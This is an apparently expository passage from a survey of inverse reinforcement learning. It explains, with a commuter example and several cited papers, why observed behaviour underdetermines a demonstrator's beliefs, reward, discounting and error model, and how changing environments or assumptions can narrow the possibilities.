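Even a perfect estimate of the dynamics doesn't show what the demonstrator believed about them. People choose according to the odds they expect, and economists usually assume that these are the real odds, an assumption they call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption and note that it is implicit in IRL methods without a transition model. For instance, averaging over the 9 jams in 30 trips with LSTDQ means assuming that the driver expected jams at that rate.

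Suppose instead that the driver believes the short road jams on 10% of mornings, while the true rate is 30%. Let L = 10 and c = 2.1. The driver expects an average loss of 1.0 on the short road, which is 1.10 less than on the long road, so he or she takes the short road on 75% of trips (with β = 1). The short road's true average loss is 3.0, so the long road is better by 0.9.

An observer who knows the true jam rate and assumes that the driver does too will infer that c − 0.3L = 1.10, and so recommend the short road every time. If the driver's inconsistency is error, the average losses compared with always taking the long road are:

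| Policy | Loss per trip |
|---|---|
| Always take the short road, as the observer recommends | 0.90 |
| Copy the driver's 75/25 split | 0.675 |
| Let the driver choose after learning the true jam rate | 0.26 |

The observer does worse by trying to improve on the driver than by copying the driver. The observer correctly infers that the driver prefers the short road, but that preference depends on a false belief. Always taking the short road removes the long-road trips that were limiting the damage. More data would only make the observer more confident. Using the logarithm of the driver's choice probabilities as a reward, as in the previous section, leads to the same bad advice.

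The inferred preferences are wrong too. An observer who knew that c = 2.1 would conclude that the driver's penalty for a jam is 3.33, a third of the true value.

The observer can also help by telling the driver the true jam rate (last row of the table). If the driver still follows the softmax rule, the share of trips on the short road falls from 75% to about 29%. The observer needs to know the jam rate for this, but not L or c.

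A driver who uses the short road most mornings would probably notice the jams eventually. False beliefs about the ferry could last much longer, because the driver rarely takes it. The observer's log also has the least data on the ferry, so it contains little that could reveal the error.

### Recovering beliefs when the reward is known

If the observer knows the driver's costs, the same equation gives the belief:

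believed jam rate = (c − 1.10/β) / L

With c = 2.1, L = 10 and β = 1, the demonstrator's inferred belief is 0.10, which the observer can compare with the true rate of 0.3. This estimate depends on β, and would be 0.155 if β were 2.

In sport, researchers have good reason to treat the reward as known. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies where professional tennis players aim their serves, assuming that the server wants to win the service game. The server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body. Each direction has a probability that the serve lands in, and a probability that the server wins the rally if it does. Both can depend on the score and on where the server aimed earlier serves.

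A server who knows these odds and maximises the chance of winning will mix serve directions only if they are equally good. Anderson and colleagues examined ten pairings of top players in detail and, for most of them, rejected the hypothesis that the directions gave equal chances of winning the point.

To explain why servers mix directions, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which servers choose the direction they believe is best, with some random error. The estimated error was very small, and the models instead explained the mixing by shifting the estimated odds away from those shown by the match results. Anderson and colleagues interpret the difference as false beliefs. One set of odds had to fit both the choices and the results, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between the two. Herman and colleagues' formulation would have given beliefs their own parameters.

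The models also differed in how far ahead they assumed the server plans. If Rafael Nadal planned to the end of each service game against Roger Federer, his choices would imply that he expected to win 64% of those games. He actually won 79%. A model in which he plans only to the end of the current point implies that he expected to win 81%, which is much more realistic. In that model, his beliefs are about right overall but wrong about which serves work best.

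Anderson and colleagues then used the odds estimated from match results to compute better strategies for the servers:

| Server and receiver | Estimated chance of winning a service game | With the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.7% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.9% |

Small gains on each point add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. A strategy that used the correct odds but looked only to the end of the point achieved nearly all of the improvement. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss to false beliefs rather than poor planning.

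No player has tested these strategies in a match. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend that players use them, because they expect receivers to adapt to such predictable strategies. Players may also know things that the data omit, such as how tired they are.

The researchers checked the strategies against 500 random variations of the estimated odds, and the advantage remained. But the variations were centred on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategies, so a serve that looked good partly by luck would also look good in most of them. A test on matches left out of the estimation would be more convincing.

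The observer has a harder task when both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, because choices depend on the two together. Wei and colleagues' prior helps by limiting how far beliefs can depart from reality, but the data can't show whether the limit is right. Asking the driver how often the short road jams would provide separate evidence. So would seeing whether the driver's choices change after learning the true rate. (Later sections consider changes in the environment and mistakes other than false beliefs.)

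### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

Even an agent with correct beliefs about its present environment can be unpredictable in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world. The paper assumes that the observer knows the utility of each outcome and has data on what follows every possible decision. It also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

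One example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. It has the correct success rates for each treatment, both overall and by blood pressure, simplified here to normal or high. Suppose 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. Among them, A always works and B works half the time. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for one patient in three.

The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The record doesn't show what would happen to patients whose blood pressure is normal only because of the drug, so the system shouldn't necessarily choose A for them, even though A always worked for patients with normal blood pressure. Some unrecorded trait, such as fitness, may affect both patients' natural blood pressure and their response to treatment.

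Patients with naturally normal blood pressure give A an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 in the overall success rate. The other 60% could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so the system's preference for A over B could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the record equally well. In one, A would work for 80% of patients on the drug and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system uses, and so can't rule out either choice.

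The observer could rule out B if more patients already had normal blood pressure. If 80% of patients were in that group, with the same success rates, A's known advantage would be 0.4 and the unknown part would be at most 0.2 in either direction, so the system would have to prefer A. Watching the system in several environments, including some where researchers have changed the relevant variables, can also narrow the range.

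If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, an observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds however much data the observer has. Relaxing the other assumptions also widens the range. In the medical example, allowing the system's beliefs to differ from reality by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance) lowers the bottom of the range from −0.4 to about −0.55.

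These limits apply to predicting what the agent will do. An observer who knows the agent's utility and learns how the new environment really works can still compute a good policy for the agent. If the agent pursues a proxy for the utility the observer sees, past behaviour again rules out nothing in the new environment unless the observer assumes something about how closely the two are related.

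## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and what narrows them down

An observer can know the dynamics exactly, watch a demonstrator who believes the right odds, collect an unlimited record, and still not know the reward. The driver's 75% share shows only that c − 0.3L = 1.10 (with β = 1). Many pairs of costs satisfy this equation, and they predict very different behaviour if roadworks raise the jam probability from 0.3 to 0.6:

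| Long road (c) | Jam (L) | Short-road share, jams at 0.3 | Short-road share, jams at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 5 | 13 | 75% | 6% |

One figure from the new conditions is enough to determine both c and L. Suppose the driver takes the short road on 55% of trips during the roadworks. The natural log of the odds, 0.55/0.45, is 0.20, so c − 0.6L = 0.20. Subtracting this equation from the first gives 0.3L = 0.90, so L = 3 and c = 2.

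With a limited number of trips, the observer can estimate L more precisely when the jam rate changes more. The standard error of L is about 1.0 with 100 trips under each jam rate. If the roadworks had raised the rate only to 0.35, the standard error would be about 6.4, and the observer could hardly rule out L = 13.

The calculation also assumes that the driver knows about the roadworks. A driver who hasn't noticed them will keep taking the short road on 75% of trips. The observer would then have c − 0.6L = 1.10 as well, and conclude that L = 0, meaning the driver doesn't mind jams.

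### Reward shaping

The three pairs in the table are versions of one another, and the same construction works in any decision process. Give each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and each time the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

γh(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, known as reward shaping, preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

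For the driver with c = 2 and L = 3, suppose the jam has a potential of 10, the fork has a potential of 3 and every other state has zero (with γ = 1). These potentials subtract 3 from the driver's reward on leaving the fork by either road, add 10 on entering a jam and subtract 10 on leaving it. The total reward for every trip falls by exactly 3, with or without a jam, so the driver has no reason to behave differently at any jam rate.

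The problem arises when the observer records the reward as one number for each state and action, as most IRL methods do. The reward of 10 for entering a jam then becomes an average reward for choosing the short road. At a jam rate of 0.3 this average is 3, which cancels the penalty of 3 for leaving the fork. This leaves a penalty of 13 in the jam and a total penalty of 5 for the long road, the last pair in the table. At a jam rate of 0.6 the average should be 6, but the recorded reward still includes only 3. The short road therefore looks worse than it is by 3, and the predicted share falls to 6%.

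### Every reward that fits

Under the softmax choice rule, choices determine only the differences between Q-values in the same state. Writing V(s) for the soft value of a state, the rule becomes ln π(a | s) = β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting that and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

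The observer can estimate everything on the right except V, which Cao and colleagues prove could be any function. If an arbitrary function v replaces V, the formula gives a reward for which the observed policy is exactly the softmax policy and v is the soft value. Adding γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) to both sides gives the Q-value, (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities sum to one, v satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and for γ below 1 it is the only solution. Changing v has the same effect as shaping, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in a softmax demonstrator's reward.

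With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers remain free. A grid of 100 squares with four moves has 400 unknown rewards and 300 constraints, which leaves 100 numbers free. In the driver's case, the four free numbers are the values of v at the fork, in the jam, on the clear road and on the long road. Assuming that the clear road and both choices at the fork have zero reward leaves one free number, and the rewards that still fit the behaviour lie on the line c − 0.3L = 1.10.

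Setting v to zero gives the reward (1/β) ln π, which an earlier section used to compare policies. It fits any softmax demonstrator perfectly because it counts an action's whole advantage as immediate reward. Cao and colleagues note that this amounts to treating the demonstrator as short-sighted. For the driver, this reward predicts a 75% share at every jam rate, as a clone would.

### Perfect maximisers, unvisited states and unknown patience

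A demonstrator who never errs reveals less. If a perfect maximiser always takes the short road at a jam rate of 0.6 and always takes the long road at 0.8, the observer learns that c lies between 0.6L and 0.8L. Trying more jam rates would narrow the ratio of c to L, but a driver with costs of 2 and 3 behaves exactly like one with costs of 20 and 30. A softmax driver's inconsistency provides the missing scale, because the observer can compare the gap between the roads with the amount of randomness. This works only if the observer knows β, which trying more jam rates doesn't reveal. (The next section considers an observer who doesn't know how the demonstrator makes decisions at all.)

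Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that always act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish ambiguity that more experiments can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in scale and an added constant. More experiments can't rule out a constant reward either, because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh therefore count an observer as successful if it recovers every non-constant reward up to scale and an added constant.

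Missing states are another reason the record can fit many rewards. A softmax demonstrator eventually tries every action, so a long enough record covers every state it can reach. But if a bridge is closed throughout the record, the driver's trips contain no information about the reward for crossing it, and any value will fit. A perfect maximiser leaves more states unvisited because it keeps to its best path. The observer knows only that going to the states off that path was no better.

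Cao and colleagues' formula holds for any discount factor below 1, so behaviour in a single environment is also consistent with any degree of patience. Suppose the long road's penalty applies at once and the jam comes one step after the choice of road. The choices then give c − 0.3γL = 1.10. A driver with γ = 1 and L = 3 behaves like one with γ = 0.5 and L = 6. Changing the jam rate doesn't distinguish these two drivers, because γ and L appear only as a product. Moving the jam one step later would distinguish them, because its weight would change from γ to γ².

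### Assumptions that single out one reward

The most direct remedy is to know the reward of one action in every state. The GenPQR method described earlier relies on this kind of normalisation, usually by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Choosing zero is harmless, because if doing nothing is really worth 5 in every state, all the inferred rewards are 5 too low and no decision changes. It is riskier to assume that doing nothing is worth the same everywhere, since sitting still at home is probably not as unpleasant as sitting still in a jam. An error in that assumption doesn't affect predictions for the current environment, so the observer can't notice it until the dynamics change. An observer who set the driver's penalty for the jam at 13 would have inferred c = 5 and been badly wrong about the roadworks.

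Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, so that an action matters only through where it leads. Comparing an action a with a reference action a₀ then gives

(1/β) ln [π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s)] = γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

The left side comes from the behaviour and shows how much more valuable the states that follow a are. There are n(k − 1) equations for n unknowns, so there may be no solution. If there is none, no state-only reward could have produced the behaviour, and the assumption is false. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then choose the v that makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

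For the driver, restricting rewards to states is not enough, because the two roads give only one comparison and three states can follow the fork. Suppose the driver could also leave ten minutes early, which cuts the risk of a jam on the short road to 10%. With L = 3, leaving early is better than leaving at the usual time by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the driver does it 1.82 times as often. The observer can recover L from that ratio, and then c. This works only if the driver doesn't mind getting up early. If the driver dislikes it by 0.4, the advantage shrinks to 0.2, and the observer infers L = 1 instead of 3, and c = 1.4.

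Cao and colleagues work out when a state-only reward is identifiable, meaning that unlimited observation of behaviour determines it up to an added constant. If the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers as many independent actions as possible next states, the reward is identifiable only if every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such links joins them. This condition fails for a commuter who is at home at every even time step and at work at every odd one. Adding x to the reward for every state at home and subtracting x/γ from the reward for every state at work leaves the commuter's behaviour unchanged, because the two adjustments cancel from one step to the next.

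A deadline can also narrow down the reward. The agent's choices on the last step depend only on the immediate rewards and any final reward, so if the observer knows the final reward, the immediate rewards are the only unknown. Choices one step earlier also depend on the value of the last step, and so on backwards. Cao and colleagues show that changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time and the actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states. In one example with three states, a deadline seven steps away is enough.

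Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, relax the requirement that the reward never changes, and look for one that fits the behaviour with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in reasonable computing time. They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible, when the observer doesn't know the features in advance.

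Both are forms of sparsity, the assumption that the simplest reward is the right one. The Laplacian prior discussed earlier, which favours rewards that are zero in most states, is an older version. Sparsity is reasonable when a task has a few goals, but the behaviour provides no support for it. For the driver, that prior selects L = 0 and c = 1.10, which predicts a 75% share during the roadworks, whatever the true costs are.

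### Watching the same preferences in several environments

A change in the environment can replace these assumptions with data, as it did for the driver. If the demonstrator has the same reward under two sets of dynamics, the formula must give the same r(s, a) for both. Setting the two versions equal gives, for each state and action,

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β) ln [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)]

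The subscripts refer to the two environments. The observer knows everything here except the 2n numbers in v₁ and v₂, and has nk equations to find them. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run: the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if exactly 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. They found the required 35 independent equations in all 100 trials with random environments of 18 states and five actions. In a gridworld with 100 squares, changing the share of moves that went in a random direction from 20% to 40% was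 enough to make the reward identifiable up to a constant.

Two demonstrators with different discount factors can serve the same purpose in a single environment. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one demonstrator. For the commute, the observer would need two drivers who hate jams equally but differ in patience, and would need to know how patient each one is. It is usually easier to find one person whose circumstances have changed than two people with identical preferences. (A later section covers what several demonstrators of different skill add.)

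When the observer has only estimates of the dynamics, counting independent equations can mislead, because small errors make dependent equations look independent. Raising the jam rate only to 0.35 is an example of this problem. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test, which requires the equations to differ by more than the estimation error could explain.

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The driver may hate rain, but no choice of road affects it, so the dislike lowers the value of both roads equally. Commuting data therefore can't reveal the dislike. An adviser doesn't need to know about it to recommend a road, but it would matter in advising the driver on whether to move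 to a drier town.

This suggests the less demanding goal of finding a reward that gives the right policy in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed environments meets this goal if and only if watching the demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the set of consistent rewards further. They tested this in a gridworld where wind pushes the agent, using experts who faced different wind patterns. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four experts, further experts added nothing, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of them had faced.

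Their other example is a firm that decides each year how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward requires 799 independent equations, but two environments supplied only 552. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. This made the reward exactly identifiable, including its additive constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state.

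### Designing the experiments

If the observer can choose the environments, a few are enough to narrow down the rewards. Amin and Singh first suppose that the observer can set any dynamics. To find the best state, it pairs the states up and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent places that state on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round of gambles halves the uncertainty about every state, so for 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough. The driver's short road is a gamble of this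 kind. A perfect maximiser with L = 3 and c = 2 would switch roads at a jam rate of c/L, or two thirds.

Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an observer with a limited list of environments, who each time picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that the number of experiments this rule needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy's. In their test, the observer could build walls in a ten-by-ten maze where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They also tried using a single maze and a rule for selecting a reward. Of over a thousand such combinations, even the best misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. For example, an agent that goes through another rewarding square on its way to the best one looks just like an agent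 taking the shortest route. The observer can distinguish these cases by adding walls that force the agent to choose between the two squares.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to softmax demonstrators. In each round, the observer picks from a finite list of known dynamics, and an expert demonstrates the task under those dynamics. A robotics laboratory, for example, could vary the weight of an object or the friction of a surface. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer knows β. The observer aims to learn weights that work under every set of dynamics on the list, using as few demonstrations as possible.

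The observer calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each candidate environment would respond to a small change in each weight. It then picks the environment that would add the most to the information it already has. In the driver example, more trips at a jam rate of 0.3 would only make the estimate of c − 0.3L more precise, while trips at 0.6 would help separate c from L.

The calculation depends on the reward, which the observer does not yet know. Suppose the observer could arrange for the short road to jam every day. If c = 2 and L = 3, the driver would still take it on 27% of trips, and the exact share would tell the observer something about the reward. If c = 5 and L = 13, the driver would practically never take it, and the observer would learn little more from 100 trips than from 10. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up phase, in which the observer goes through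 the list in order and starts to select only once it has a rough estimate of the reward.

They prove that, for every set of dynamics on the list, the expected loss is at most

(information still to be gained there) × (squared uncertainty about the reward)

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this comes to

d\* d / (nm)

Here d is the number of independent directions in which the listed dynamics can reveal the reward, and d\* is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The loss shrinks with 1/n because, once the estimate is close, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the estimated weights, which usually shrinks with 1/√n. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas the guarantee for going through the list in order gets worse as the list grows. The result requires that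 the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds. It also requires that m is not too large, since beyond a certain point more demonstrations in the same environment no longer improve the bound.

For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more data. It depends on how much the new environment relies on parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics could reveal. The observer would need a more varied list to reduce this term, because selecting well from the existing list doesn't affect it.

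The loss in these guarantees is zero when the learned policy acts exactly as the expert would in the new environment, including the expert's softmax randomness. The theorems are therefore about matching the expert there. An observer who wants to outperform the expert can plan with the recovered reward, but must still decide how much of the expert's randomness is error.

### How much selection saves

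Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of dynamics to choose from, and varied how much the ten differed. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing among them brought no benefit, and methods that only imitate remained competitive. The next table covers the case where all ten differed to a similar degree and the case where some were similar and others isolated. It shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

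| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier selection method (environment design) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Going through the list in order | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitation trained to withstand varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
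| Adversarial imitation, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

IRL with demonstrations from a single environment did worse than cloning on both lists. This is probably because behaviour in one environment leaves part of the reward arbitrary, and that part affects which actions are chosen when planning under new dynamics. On the evenly varied list, nearly all of the improvement came from using several environments, and how the observer chose them made little difference. On the uneven list, selecting environments cut the loss by about a third compared with going through the list in order. The environments selected there were mostly either typical of the list or very unlike the rest.

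The largest saving came in a navigation task with 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss that going through the list reached with 100, hence the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. But the theorems don't cover this version of selection, which had no warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward and can't be calculated in advance, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations. They consider the warm-up too cautious and leave open how to shorten it without losing the guarantee.

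The method often chose mazes that the expert couldn't solve, but demonstrations in such mazes can still be useful. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, and the observer learns that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because each time the observer updates the reward, it must work out the best policy for every environment it has used. All the tests used small environments with a finite number of states. Villin and colleagues suggest using a neural network to learn the features for larger problems, but have not tried it.

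The demonstrators were artificial and followed the softmax rule exactly, with the β that the observer assumed. A wrong β adds an error that grows with the square of the relative mismatch and that more demonstrations can't remove. The demonstrators also adapted to each new environment immediately. A person in a newly rearranged laboratory may need many attempts to adapt, and until then the observer would mistake old habits for preferences.

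## When the demonstrator's mistakes are read as preferences

Watching the same demonstrator in several environments can resolve most of the ambiguity in a reward, but only if the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses. Otherwise, far more explanations fit the observed choices. The driver's trips show that β × (c − 0.3L) = 1.10, and the examples so far have used a positive β. If β is negative, the driver is more likely to choose the road they like less. For example, a driver with L = −3, c = −2 and β = −1 enjoys both jams and the long road, but behaves exactly like a driver with L = 3, c = 2 and β = 1 at every jam rate.

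### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner. It includes all the demonstrator's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy π that results from applying a planner p to a reward R:

p(R) = π

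A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R produce the same policy. Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner also can't reduce the worst-case loss much. Suppose each road's reward lies between −1 and 1, so the worst possible choice loses 2. Choosing a road at random loses 1 in the worst case, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

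The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Given any pair that fits, one short instruction (apply the planner to the reward) yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code are also enough to turn the policy into several absurd pairs. For a driver who always takes the short road, they are:

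| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the driver's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what he or she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 otherwise | Hates every action he or she takes |

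These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Mindermann and Armstrong also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward hardly changes a pair's complexity, so an explanation with exactly the opposite preferences is about as simple as the right one. Both results hold for any programming language in which these conversions are short.

They then conjecture that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. One argument is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds when the questions come in a different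 order, so a particular division into planner and reward contains information that the policy does not. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour.

### Does the argument need the conjecture?

Occam's razor can fail even where the conjecture is false. A chess program that searches for the position with the highest score has a simple planner and a simple reward, so the correct planner-reward pair is about as short as possible. But an absurd pair that contains the same program and gives a reward of 1 for whatever move the program outputs can be only slightly longer.

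How much a slight difference in complexity matters depends on the prior. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit advantage would favour the right pair by about 1,000 to 1. The theorems allow for such an advantage, but a different programming language could reverse it. Simplicity gives even less reason to prefer a maximiser of R to a minimiser of −R, since "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" are equally simple instructions.

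The conjecture itself has weaker support. Disagreement about rationality shows that specifying one particular division into planner and reward takes extra information. It doesn't show that every acceptable division is complex. If many are acceptable, the simplest may need little extra information.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. This would penalise the pair that rewards whatever the driver does if its planner had to run the policy once for every possible action, but a slightly longer planner can recognise this kind of reward and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the absurd pairs in the table, but other absurd pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

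Evidence about how the demonstrator reaches a decision can help when several preferences fit the same behaviour. In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and expect to because her cards are strong. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and expect him to because he seems confident. Both explanations fit her call, but they imply exactly opposite rewards. Someone who could read Alice's decision algorithm might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew what its variables stood for. They could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting that would require further assumptions.

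The same ambiguity affects a system that can influence the people it learns from. If it shows them a manipulative advert and they buy the product, the purchase could mean that they like the product or that the advert has overridden their judgement, and the rest of their behaviour fits both explanations.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, reaches a similar conclusion without measuring complexity. He imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

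Unlike in most of machine learning, a more accurate model isn't necessarily better here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the observer imitate that person. To do better than the person, the observer needs a model of human error to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard as mistakes. In Christiano's words, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Models that divide the same behaviour differently into preferences and mistakes make the same predictions, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The careless driver and the driver with errands in the first section are an example.

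Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their preferences.

### Which errors in the model are harmless

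If the observer can't have a perfect model, it matters how much an imperfect one costs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for an observer with unlimited data. The observer assumes that a demonstrator with reward R follows the policy f(R), but the demonstrator actually follows g(R). The observer sees g(R) and settles on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The assumed model f is robust to this misspecification if R̂ is always equivalent to R, whatever R is. (The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct.)

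"Equivalent" can have a strict or a lenient meaning. Under the strict one, two rewards must rank all policies in the same order, while under the lenient one they need only have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate's theorem for the softmax choice rule, with optimal Q-values and the strict meaning, is as follows:

*For any β > 0, the softmax model with inverse temperature β, dynamics p and discount factor γ is robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is a softmax model with the same p and γ but a different positive inverse temperature, which may depend on R in any way.*

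A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. A matching theorem covers the version of the softmax rule that uses soft Q-values.

The theorem lets β vary with the reward but not with the state. Suppose the driver passes two forks on each trip. At the first, one road is better by 1.10, and the driver chooses with β = 1, taking the better road 75% of the time. At the second, one road is better by 2.20, but the driver is tired by then and chooses with β = 0.25, taking the better road 63% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 at both forks infers a gap of only 0.55 at the second and wrongly concludes that a mistake at the first fork is worse than one at the second.

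The observer would still recommend the right road at both forks, which shows how much more the lenient meaning allows. Under that meaning, the softmax model is robust to any demonstrator who, in each state, takes every action at least occasionally and the best one more often than any other. This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not the driver who thought that jams were rare and took the worse road on most trips. A model that assumes perfect maximisation is not robust to any misspecification, even under the lenient meaning.

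### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, again even under the lenient meaning. Suppose the driver who thought jams were rare instead knows the true rate, but gives the jam only a third of its full weight because it comes one step after the choice of road. The driver's choices are the same as before, and an observer who overlooks the impatience again recommends the short road every time. The observer can't tell from the trips whether the impatience is a genuine preference. If it is, the advice is right, but if the driver would, on reflection, want to give the jam its full weight, the advice again loses 0.9 per trip.

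The paper reports that even small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Reward shaping gives an example for the discount factor. With γ = 0.90, a potential of 1,000 in one state adds 900 on entry, which cancels the discounted loss on leaving. For an agent with γ = 0.91, that loss is worth 910, so entering the state lowers its return by 10. A larger potential would lower it further. These are worst-case results and don't mean that every reward leads to a large error.

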